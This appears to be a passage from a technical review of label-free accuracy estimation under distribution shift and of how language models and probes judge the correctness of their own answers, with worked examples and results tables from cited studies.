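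Ruling out far-fetched worlds doesn't remove the problem. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that two of the most commonly assumed kinds of shift can produce identical inputs but different error rates. The disease test from the first section illustrates this. In the clinic, where one patient in ten is sick, 13.5% of results are positive and 94.5% of all results are right. At a new site, 30% of results are positive.

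| What stays the same at the new site | Share of people who are sick | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that a positive or negative result is right (covariate shift) | 20.8% | 89.2% |
| The share of sick people detected and of healthy people wrongly flagged (change in class proportions) | 29.4% | 93.5% |

The test results don't show which row is true. Garg and colleagues also prove that, without restrictions on the classifier, estimating accuracy requires enough assumptions to determine how likely each label is for each input. For example, two classifiers might differ only on one kind of image, which the first labels "ape" and the second "bear". Anyone who could estimate both accuracies would know which label is right more often for those images.

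Every label-free estimate therefore depends on an assumption about the shift, whether or not its inventors state it.

### Average confidence and difference of confidences

The simplest estimate is the average softmax confidence on the new data. It is accurate only if average confidence matches accuracy on that data, but classifiers often become overconfident after a shift.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed using the change in average confidence instead. With $a$ for accuracy and $\bar c$ for average confidence, the estimate is

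$$\hat a_{\text{new}} = a_{\text{old}} - (\bar c_{\text{old}} - \bar c_{\text{new}})$$

If a classifier has 90% accuracy and 95% average confidence on old data, and its average confidence falls to 84% on new data, the average confidence method predicts 84% accuracy. The difference of confidences method subtracts the 11-point fall in confidence from the old accuracy and predicts 79%. This accounts for the classifier's overconfidence on the old data, but is accurate only if the overconfidence stays the same size. If accuracy falls by twice as many points as confidence, the true accuracy is 68%.

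Guillory and colleagues therefore also fitted a regression to predict the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence. They fitted it on artificially altered ImageNet photographs and tested it with 12 networks on six natural shifts, including video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. They tested it separately on ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen to fool classifiers.

| Method | Average error, natural shifts | Average error, ImageNet-A |
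|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy hasn't changed | 23 points | 87 points |
| Average confidence | 9.2 | 47.6 |
| Difference of confidences with regression | 5.0 | 38.9 |

Without the regression, the difference of confidences had an average error of 7.2 points on natural shifts. The regression needs labels for the altered photographs, but it can reuse the original labels because blurring a photograph doesn't change what it shows.

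The relation learned from altered images doesn't always hold on new data. On two kinds of blur, the method did worse than average confidence. It also brought no improvement for a network trained on heavily altered images, probably because that network reacts differently to the alterations used for the regression. Tests on artificial changes can also be misleading. The Fréchet distance, which compares the features of old and new images, tied for first place on artificial shifts, with an error of 3.9 points, but did no better than average confidence on natural ones.

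### Counting the cases below a threshold

Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), estimates the error rate on new data as the share of cases whose confidence falls below a threshold. If the classifier's error rate on old labelled data is 10%, the engineer sets the threshold so that 10% of the old cases fall below it. If 27% of the new cases fall below the same threshold, the predicted accuracy is 73%.

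Some outputs below the threshold can be right, and some above it can be wrong. Among 1,000 old cases with 100 errors, the 100 cases below the threshold might include 55 wrong outputs and 45 right ones, which leaves 45 errors above it. The error count is still correct because the two groups of 45 cancel out. ATC assumes that, on the new data, right outputs below the threshold are still as common as wrong outputs above it. If a new scanner causes many errors above the threshold, ATC will overestimate accuracy.

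Garg and colleagues compared the methods after temperature scaling on old data. The table gives average errors in percentage points, with entropy as ATC's confidence score.

| Change | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, corruption | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Animals, same sub-classes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
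| Animals, new sub-classes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new sub-classes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row, but an error of 11 or 18 points is too large for most decisions. The last two rows matter most in practice because new sub-classes are a common reason to want an estimate.

Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple model in which ATC estimates accuracy exactly. The classifier relies partly on a misleading feature, such as snow in photographs of wolves, and the shift changes only how often that feature accompanies the label. The errors and the cases below the threshold all come from images where the feature suggests the wrong class, so the two counts rise and fall together. The accuracy estimate can be too high if the shift also narrows the range of the reliable feature, such as the animal's shape.

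### Disagreement between two training runs

Another group of methods uses more than one classifier. Two networks that each err on 10% of cases can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) found that networks trained on separate data disagreed about as often as either one erred. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found nearly the same when both networks learned from the same images and differed only in their random starting weights or the order of the images.

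Their explanation is that the votes of many training runs tend to be calibrated. Take a two-class problem and all the inputs that a share $q$ of runs would label "ape". Two random runs disagree on such an input if one votes "ape" and the other doesn't:

$$P(\text{disagree}) = q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

If the votes are calibrated, a share $q$ of these inputs are apes. A random run is wrong on an ape with probability $1-q$ and on a bear with probability $q$, so its error rate is also $q(1-q) + (1-q)q$. The two rates match because the true label has the same distribution as the vote of one more run. With $q = 0.9$, both rates are 18%.

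Networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images had an average error rate of 33.6% and a disagreement rate of 34.8% when the runs used different training images and starting weights. When only the order of the images differed, the error rate was 33.5% and the disagreement rate was 30.2%. Runs that share training data also share more mistakes, so their disagreement underestimates the error rate.

Estimating accuracy from disagreement between runs assumes that their votes are still calibrated on the new data. As with dropout, the method misses any mistake that all the runs share. Jiang and colleagues tested networks across photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched the error rate except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Garg and colleagues found that accuracy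 estimates based on disagreement were off by 17.9 points on Amazon reviews and by 23.5 points on animals from new sub-classes.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) found in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that calibration can worsen as disagreement rises, which is when an operator most needs the estimate. Like Jiang and colleagues, they point out that checking calibration on new data requires labels.

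### When agreement and accuracy follow the same line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, don't require disagreement to equal the error rate. They start from an earlier finding by Miller and colleagues that, on many shifts, the accuracies of different networks on old and new data fall on a straight line. The line appears after a transformation, $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645. Accuracy on the new data then follows

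$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) = m\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{old}}) + b$$

Finding the slope $m$ and intercept $b$ from accuracies would require labels for the new data. Baek and colleagues found that the rates at which pairs of networks agree usually follow almost the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels.

For CIFAR-10 photographs with added fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a network with 95% accuracy on clean images, this line gives $0.870 \times 1.645 - 0.239 = 1.192$, or 88.3% accuracy in fog. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

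The best version, ALine-D, also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the new images. The table compares average errors in percentage points.

| New data | ALine-D | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| New ImageNet photographs | 2.1 | 1.1 | 66.2 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Tissue from another hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 |
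| Wildlife at new camera sites | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 |

The error of 66.2 for average confidence is far higher than the single-digit errors the other studies found on natural ImageNet shifts, so it is a poor guide to how well that method works.

Neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line on the tissue and wildlife images. An operator can plot the agreements before trusting the estimate, which may be unreliable if the points are scattered. A straight plot does not guarantee a good estimate, because the assumption that accuracy follows the same line rests on past experiments and has not been proved. The slopes matched only for neural networks, while agreement and accuracy followed different lines for random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods.

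ALine-D needs at least three classifiers, but they can be copies of one classifier saved at different points in a training run. With such copies, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 percentage points on a new version of CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on new ImageNet photographs.

### A bound from the most hostile plausible labels

An operator deciding whether to deploy a classifier may prefer a cautious upper limit on its error rate to a best guess. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, compute such a limit by training a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. The critic's predictions are one possible set of true labels, consistent with the old data, under which the first classifier would perform badly on the new data.

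The disagreement discrepancy $\hat\Delta$ is the critic's rate of disagreement on new data minus its rate on old data. With $n_S$ old and $n_T$ new cases, the bound is

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} \le \text{error}_{\text{old}} + \hat\Delta + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance that sampling error breaks the bound. Suppose the old error rate is 10%, the critic disagrees on 2% of old cases and 25% of new ones, and there are 5,000 cases of each kind. At $\delta = 0.01$ the last term is 4.8 points, so the bound is 37.8%. With only 68 new cases, as in some of Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, the last term is at least 18 points.

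The critic is a simple linear function of the classifier's features or logits. The method assumes that, from the old data to the new, the classifier's disagreement with the true labels increases no more than its disagreement with the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. Its advantage is that an engineer can reason about when it will fail. Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image collections.

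| Method | Average error | Shifts on which the true error rate stayed within the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% |
| Critic using logits | 15.0 | 99% |
| Critic using all features | 28.1 | 100% |

An estimator that overestimated and underestimated accuracy equally often would have about 50% in the last column. ATC overestimated it on 70% of the shifts, so its predicted accuracy is a poor basis for a safety margin.

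As Rosenfeld and Garg predicted, the bound was less reliable for networks trained to produce similar features for old and new images. This training makes it hard for a critic to treat the two sets differently, so the discrepancy stays small even if the classifier is often wrong. When the critic used logits, the bound held on only 75% of shifts for these networks.

The bound also depends on how well the critic is trained. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) examines the smooth losses that replace disagreement during training. With an unsuitable loss, the critic can fail to reach the largest possible discrepancy, which makes the bound look tighter but leaves it invalid.

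### Alarms for harmful shift

Sometimes an operator needs only a warning that accuracy has dropped. A test for any change in the inputs also flags harmless changes, such as a larger share of easy cases. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) designed an alarm called CALD to avoid this. They tested it on two current tabular foundation models, TabPFN v2.5 and TabICL v2. These networks are pretrained on millions of artificial tables. Given a table of labelled examples, they classify new rows without further training.

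CALD adapts the idea of the critic. It briefly retrains the model's last layers to label a set of old cases correctly while contradicting the model's original predictions on a new batch. If the new batch resembles the old cases, the two goals conflict and the loss on the old cases stays high. If the batch is different, the retrained layers can do both and the loss falls. CALD first runs this procedure on 50 batches of old data, then raises an alarm if the loss for a new batch is lower than about 95% of those losses. When nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% plus 1/51, or about 7%, provided the settings are fixed in advance.

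Nguyen and colleagues used 14 data sets, seven of tables and seven of image or text features. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. The following averages, calculated from their results, weight each data set equally.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Softmax confidence | 95% | 55% |
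| Maximum mean discrepancy, a general test for changed inputs | 94% | 83% |
| GradOrth, a score based on gradients | 76% | 36% |

With TabICL, CALD caught on average as many harmful shifts as softmax confidence and raised fewer false alarms. With TabPFN, it caught about as many as GradOrth but raised more false alarms. These averages only partly support Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that no existing monitor matches CALD's trade-off between catching harmful shifts and avoiding false alarms. CALD's figures may also overstate its performance, because the researchers chose its learning rate for each data set using known shifted data, though they report similar average performance with a fixed rate.

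CALD's clearest success was on income data, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift. CALD never raised an alarm, while softmax confidence always did. On bank marketing data, CALD almost always raised an alarm when accuracy fell by 4.4 points. This counts as a false alarm because the fall was smaller than the 4.8-point limit, but it might well matter to a bank.

CALD assumes that the model does badly on batches that are easy to contradict. This can't always be true, because accuracy changes with the share of inputs in the regions where the model errs, while the alarm also reacts to changes elsewhere. The proof behind CALD covers only very large shifts, and its condition held on none of the ten data sets where Nguyen and colleagues checked it. Their measurements did support the proposed mechanism, the conflict between the two goals, on nine of the ten. The method does not cover changes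 in class proportions alone or in the correct label for a given input.

### How many labels would check an estimate

A random sample of labelled new cases needs no assumption about the shift. If the true accuracy is $a$, the number of labels that puts the measured accuracy within five percentage points of it 95% of the time is approximately

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{0.05^2}$$

| True accuracy | Labels needed |
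|---|---|
| 90% | 139 |
| 80% | 246 |
| 73% | 303 |
| 50% | 385 |

Since the true accuracy is unknown, labeling 385 examples is the safe choice. Hoeffding's inequality, which avoids the normal approximation, requires 738. To check ATC's prediction of 73%, a hospital could label 385 slides. If 62% of the classifier's outputs were right, with a margin of error of about five points, the prediction would clearly be too high.

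A small labeled sample can estimate accuracy better than the label-free methods on difficult shifts. With 100 labels, the estimate is off by at most about four points on average, while ATC was off by 11 and 18 points on new sub-classes. On the natural ImageNet shifts, ATC was off by only 0.8 points on average, and matching that could take about 2,000 labels.

These numbers are valid only if the labelled cases are independent random draws from the new data. Frames from one drive are not independent, and neither are slides from one patient. Sampling only the cases the system refused would make the classifier look worse than it is.

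## Language models judging their own answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When the answer is a label, a name or a date, someone can score it right or wrong, so it can have a monitor, as a classifier's label can. But people ask language models about almost any subject in almost any format, so their questions nearly always differ from those used to tune the monitor.

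### Token probability and stated confidence

Before writing each token, the model computes a softmax over all possible next tokens. If it answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the probability of that token is a softmax confidence like an image classifier's. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the probability of the whole text is the product

$$P(\text{answer}) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p_t$$

Multiplying the token probabilities penalizes long answers. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a product of 0.60. The geometric mean removes the effect of length, but it can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If nine tokens in a sentence have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, a name, has 0.40, the geometric mean is still 0.90.

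Token probability depends on the wording of an answer as well as its content. A model that strongly favours Canberra as the capital of Australia may split its probability between "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so the probability of any one of them understates the model's confidence in the answer.

A simpler method is to ask the model for an answer and a percentage for how confident it is. This can be used even when the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. However, the model generates the percentage as text, and nothing in the procedure makes it match how often such answers are right.

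### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to separate uncertainty about facts from variation in wording. The engineer samples several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. The engineer then computes the entropy as for a classifier, using the share $p_k$ of answers in each group as the probabilities.

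Suppose ten samples name three different cities as the capital of Australia.

| Meaning | Samples | $p_k$ | $-p_k \ln p_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.898 |

If all ten answers were worded differently, the entropy without grouping would be $\ln 10$, or 2.30, even if they all meant Canberra.

This monitor misses consistent mistakes. If all ten sampled answers are Sydney, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten were Canberra. With nine for Sydney and one for Canberra, it is 0.33, so this wrong answer looks safer than the right one in the table. More samples would give a more precise estimate of the model's answer probabilities, but they can't show that the most probable answer is false. Disagreement between dropout runs has the same weakness.

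Generating ten samples also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained probes to estimate semantic entropy from a single answer. Even a probe that estimated it perfectly would miss any mistake that the model repeats in every sample.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model holds at one layer while it processes a token. To build one, an engineer asks the model questions with known answers, records the hidden state $h$ each time, and notes whether the answer was right. A logistic regression then learns weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that turn the hidden state into an estimated probability of a right answer:

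$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h(x) + b)}}$$

The engineer picks the layer on separate validation questions. The language model itself doesn't change, and the probe adds almost no computation.

Unlike semantic entropy, a probe learns from labels, so it can in principle catch a mistake that the model repeats every time. But it may learn the wrong cue. If the model gets most sport questions in the training set right and most chemistry questions wrong, a probe that only recognizes sport will score well, but it will be useless on a set of chemistry questions of mixed difficulty.

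### Refusing unfamiliar questions

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang tested a system trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages on a mix of similar questions and questions from other collections. A second model, the calibrator, decided which questions to refuse. It learned from the system's mistakes on familiar questions and on one unfamiliar collection, different from the one used in the test. At 80% accuracy on the questions it answered, the system could answer 56% of all questions with the calibrator and 48% when its own probabilities determined which to refuse.

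In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues showed a language model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. They also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there.

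Many tests score a refusal to answer no higher than a wrong answer. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the programming benchmark SWE-bench gives a wrong solution the same score as a response that expresses uncertainty. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore raises the expected score, however much harm a wrong answer would do in use.

### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

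The most widely reported test of stated confidence is Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. As *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains, each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The calibration error is a root mean square, for which *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of mathematical proofs, gives the formula:

$$\text{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\bigr)^2}$$

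Here $B_k$ is a bin of answers with similar confidence. Squaring gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does. If half the answers have a gap of 40 points and the other half have none, the ECE is 20 points and the RMS error is 28.

The last column of the table shows roughly what the error would be if the model had claimed 100% confidence every time.

| Date of figures | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
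|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Most accurate listed | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| 1 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| 1 May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| 24 November 2026 | Most accurate listed | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| 24 November 2026 | Second most accurate | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |

The first row comes from Scale AI's old leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, and the last two rows come from its successor, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. The May figures are also Scale's, as reproduced in the Wikipedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*.

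The 11-point fall in the leader's calibration error between August 2025 and November 2026 is weak evidence of better self-assessment, because a more accurate model has less room for overconfidence. The calibration error of a model that always claimed certainty would have fallen by about 30 points over the same period. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's stated confidence was hardly better calibrated than a constant 100% would have been. The model in the last row is more encouraging, because it was about as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but had a calibration error of 20 instead of 51.

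The way the exam's questions were chosen also makes models look overconfident. Scale Labs explains that a question could enter only if several leading models of the time got it wrong. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the questions to which it assigns 80% confidence. If an exam keeps mostly the ones it got wrong, its accuracy on them will be far below 80%. The effect should be weaker for newer models, since the questions weren't selected against them, but they may make many of the same mistakes as the older models.

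Faulty answer keys add to the measured calibration error. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected many of the questions and tested Gemini 3 Pro again. On the full set, the model's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 48.2% and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49. On the revised questions alone, calibration error fell from 74 to 45. Some of the apparent overconfidence therefore came from right answers that had been marked wrong, but most of the error remained.

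A model can have a low calibration error and still give bad answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that a model has a calibration error of zero if it is always wrong and always states 0% confidence.

### The same model on different tasks

How well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy varies greatly with the task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared models' average confidence with their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracies on real and generated portraits. Most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick's stated confidence averaged 87.5%, but its balanced accuracy was 58.3%. In July, the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.1 points. That is a good average result, but overconfidence on some portraits could have offset underconfidence on others.

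A version of the same model was badly calibrated on research mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra how likely it was to resolve each of 100 conjectures in geometric analysis. The model substantially overestimated its chances, but ranking the conjectures by its confidence could still help a mathematician choose which to try first. Someone who had seen the good calibration on portraits would therefore have been wrong to take the percentages for conjectures literally.

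*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) is a September audit of models from six labs, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models gave a confidence above 80 for 120 of their 167 wrong answers and below 50 for only 15. A refusal threshold of 80 would have let through nearly three quarters of the errors in this test, where the relevant evidence was buried.

### A frozen probe for binding errors

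Hidden states can contain an answer that the model fails to give. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested this by asking a model to match people to duties. Each prompt lists eight pairs, such as "pilot: fold" and "baker: sweep", followed by 64 random tokens, and then asks for one person's duty. The pairs are new each time, so the model can't know the answer from its training data. A wrong answer is a binding error, because the model has attached the wrong duty to the person.

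Their probe predicts the duty rather than whether the model is right. On trials the model got wrong, the probe named the correct duty about 32% of the time, averaged over 14 models, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight listed duties. The hidden state therefore often contained the right answer when the model gave a wrong one.

The probe's confidence alone is a poor monitor for the same reason. It can be high because the probe has found the right duty, even though the model has named a different one. Ravulapalli and colleagues therefore give the confidence a sign:

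$$c = \begin{cases} +\text{conf}_{\text{probe}} & \text{if the probe and the model agree} \\ -\text{conf}_{\text{probe}} & \text{if they disagree} \end{cases}$$

If the probe is 80% confident in "fold", the score is 0.8 when the model answers "fold" and −0.8 when it answers "sweep".

Across 16 models, this score's AUROC was on average 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence, measured by the margin between its two highest logits. Without the sign, the advantage was only 0.003. The signed score also beat agreement among 16 sampled answers by 0.065. It beat entropy, which requires no probe, by 0.025, but the 95% interval ran from −0.025 to 0.078, so entropy may be just as good.

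Ravulapalli and colleagues tested transfer by training the probe once for each of six models, freezing it, and changing the prompts. The table shows the signed score's advantage in AUROC over the model's own confidence, with averages calculated from their results for each model.

| Change in the prompts | Average advantage | Lowest of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 0.018 |
| New names and duties | 0.110 | 0.039 |
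| New distracting text | 0.104 | 0.032 |
| Different amount of interference | 0.086 | 0.040 |
| New names, duties and distracting text | 0.074 | −0.081 |
| Different interference and distracting text | 0.073 | −0.149 |

The probe's advantage averaged 0.100 over the three single changes, with a 95% interval of 0.065 to 0.136, and was positive for every model. With two changes at once, it became negative for OLMoE-1B-7B, the model the probe had already helped least.

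These are differences between two monitors, so they don't show how well either one worked after the change. If both lost 0.1 in AUROC, the difference would stay the same. The comparison also uses the model's confidence instead of entropy, the strongest alternative in the main test. The models are small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters, and every answer is a single token.

Even so, the probe seems to detect something that affects the answer. When Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed the hidden state towards the probe's choice wherever that differed from the model's answer, accuracy rose on all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. The probe did much worse on a variant of the task in which a later instruction overwrote a pair. When the model answered this variant wrongly, the probe recovered the right duty only slightly more often than chance, even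 when the variant was no harder for the model than the original task.

### Robot failures outside the tuning data

Models that judge whether a robot has completed its task show the opposite result. For *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. They showed each recording and its instruction to 13 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and asked whether the attempt had succeeded. Unlike the monitors in earlier sections, which read a robot model's own movements, these models receive only the recording and the instruction.

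Five of the 13 models had been fine-tuned to detect robot failures. The table compares each with the general model it was built from, using balanced accuracy averaged over 13 sources, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Fine-tuned detector | Its score | Base model's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 | −0.002 |
| FailSense | 0.503 | 0.506 | −0.003 |
| RoboFAC | 0.514 | 0.555 | −0.040 |
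| RoboReward | 0.619 | 0.675 | −0.057 |
| ViFailback | 0.587 | 0.675 | −0.088 |

The first two differences are too small to mean anything, since each average has a standard error of roughly 0.01. Although Guardian and its base model nearly tied overall, their scores differed widely on some sources. Fine-tuning raised the average from about 0.57 to about 0.80 on two familiar sources, which came from Guardian's own developers, but lowered it from 0.639 to 0.596 on the other 11.

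RoboFAC shows how the original test can hide such a problem. Its developers reported an accuracy of 80.6% on a set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. On 60 of their recordings, half of them successes, it labelled 58 as failures. A detector that labels every attempt a failure would have scored 79.7% on the original test and 50% on the balanced one.

The best general model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. The comparison left out the largest models of 2026, so stronger judges may exist. No model scored above 0.60 on the hardest recordings, which showed assembly work, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated. Longer reasoning was not associated with better judgment. Gemma 4, the strongest open model tested, wrote an average of 1,868 characters of reasoning before wrong verdicts and 1,464 before right ones. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised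 Gemini 3 Flash's average by 2.3 points.

### What changed in each test

The binding study and FailBench both test a monitor away from its training data, but they have little else in common.

| | Binding errors | FailBench |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | One or two features of an artificial prompt | Robot, camera, task, cause of failure and labelling rules together |
| What the training altered | A separate probe; the model stayed the same | The weights of the judging model |
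| What the monitor judges | The model's own answer | A robot's attempt on video |
| Compared with | The model's own confidence | The model before fine-tuning |

The probe was tested on the same task with new words or new distractions, while the robot detectors were tested on new tasks and sometimes with a new definition of failure. In RH20T, one of the sources, a completed movement that misses its goal is a failure. Navasardyan and colleagues counted an attempt from BotFails, another source, as a failure if any frame showed an anomaly, so a detector that learns only one of these definitions can't satisfy both.

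Fine-tuning can also damage abilities the base model already had, whereas an engineer can discard a probe that stops working. The results don't show that probes generally transfer better than fine-tuning, because nobody tested both on the same change in the data.

### Probes on new subjects and tasks

Results vary widely when a correctness probe is trained on one data set and tested on another. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained probes on trivia questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly, before it had written anything. The probes transferred to other collections of questions clearly better than predictors that used only the question's text. But on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, neither the probes nor the alternatives predicted success well.

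*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports much worse transfer from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On science, common-sense and fact-checking questions, the probes' AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66. On HaluEval, a set of invented answers, it was between 0.18 and 0.47, so the probes tended to score wrong answers above right ones. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the hidden states did contain a usable signal, but in an almost completely different direction from the one the TruthfulQA probe had learned. An operator without labels from the new data could not detect this failure.

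Transfer between two datasets can also work better in one direction than the other. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes to predict how a model would judge its own answer when asked to verify it. A probe trained on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, had an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia questions, close to the 0.986 of a probe trained on trivia. The probe trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.587 on MNLI, compared with 0.868 for the one trained on MNLI.

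Probes that work on new data for one model may not work for another. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested probes within and across three data sets and compared them with a rule that always predicts the more common outcome. The Llama probes beat the rule by 18.9 points on their own data and by 15.2 on new data. The Gemma and Qwen probes also beat it on their own data, but on average they did worse than the rule on new data.

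More varied training data is the best-supported remedy. When *The Confidence Manifold* trained probes on three data sets together and tested them on a fourth, the AUROC for Mistral-7B rose by 0.42 on science questions and 0.33 on common-sense questions. All five instruction-tuned models improved, while the older GPT-2 models gained at most 0.05. Kamath, Jia and Liang found something similar in 2020, when training their calibrator on mistakes from one unfamiliar collection improved its performance on another.
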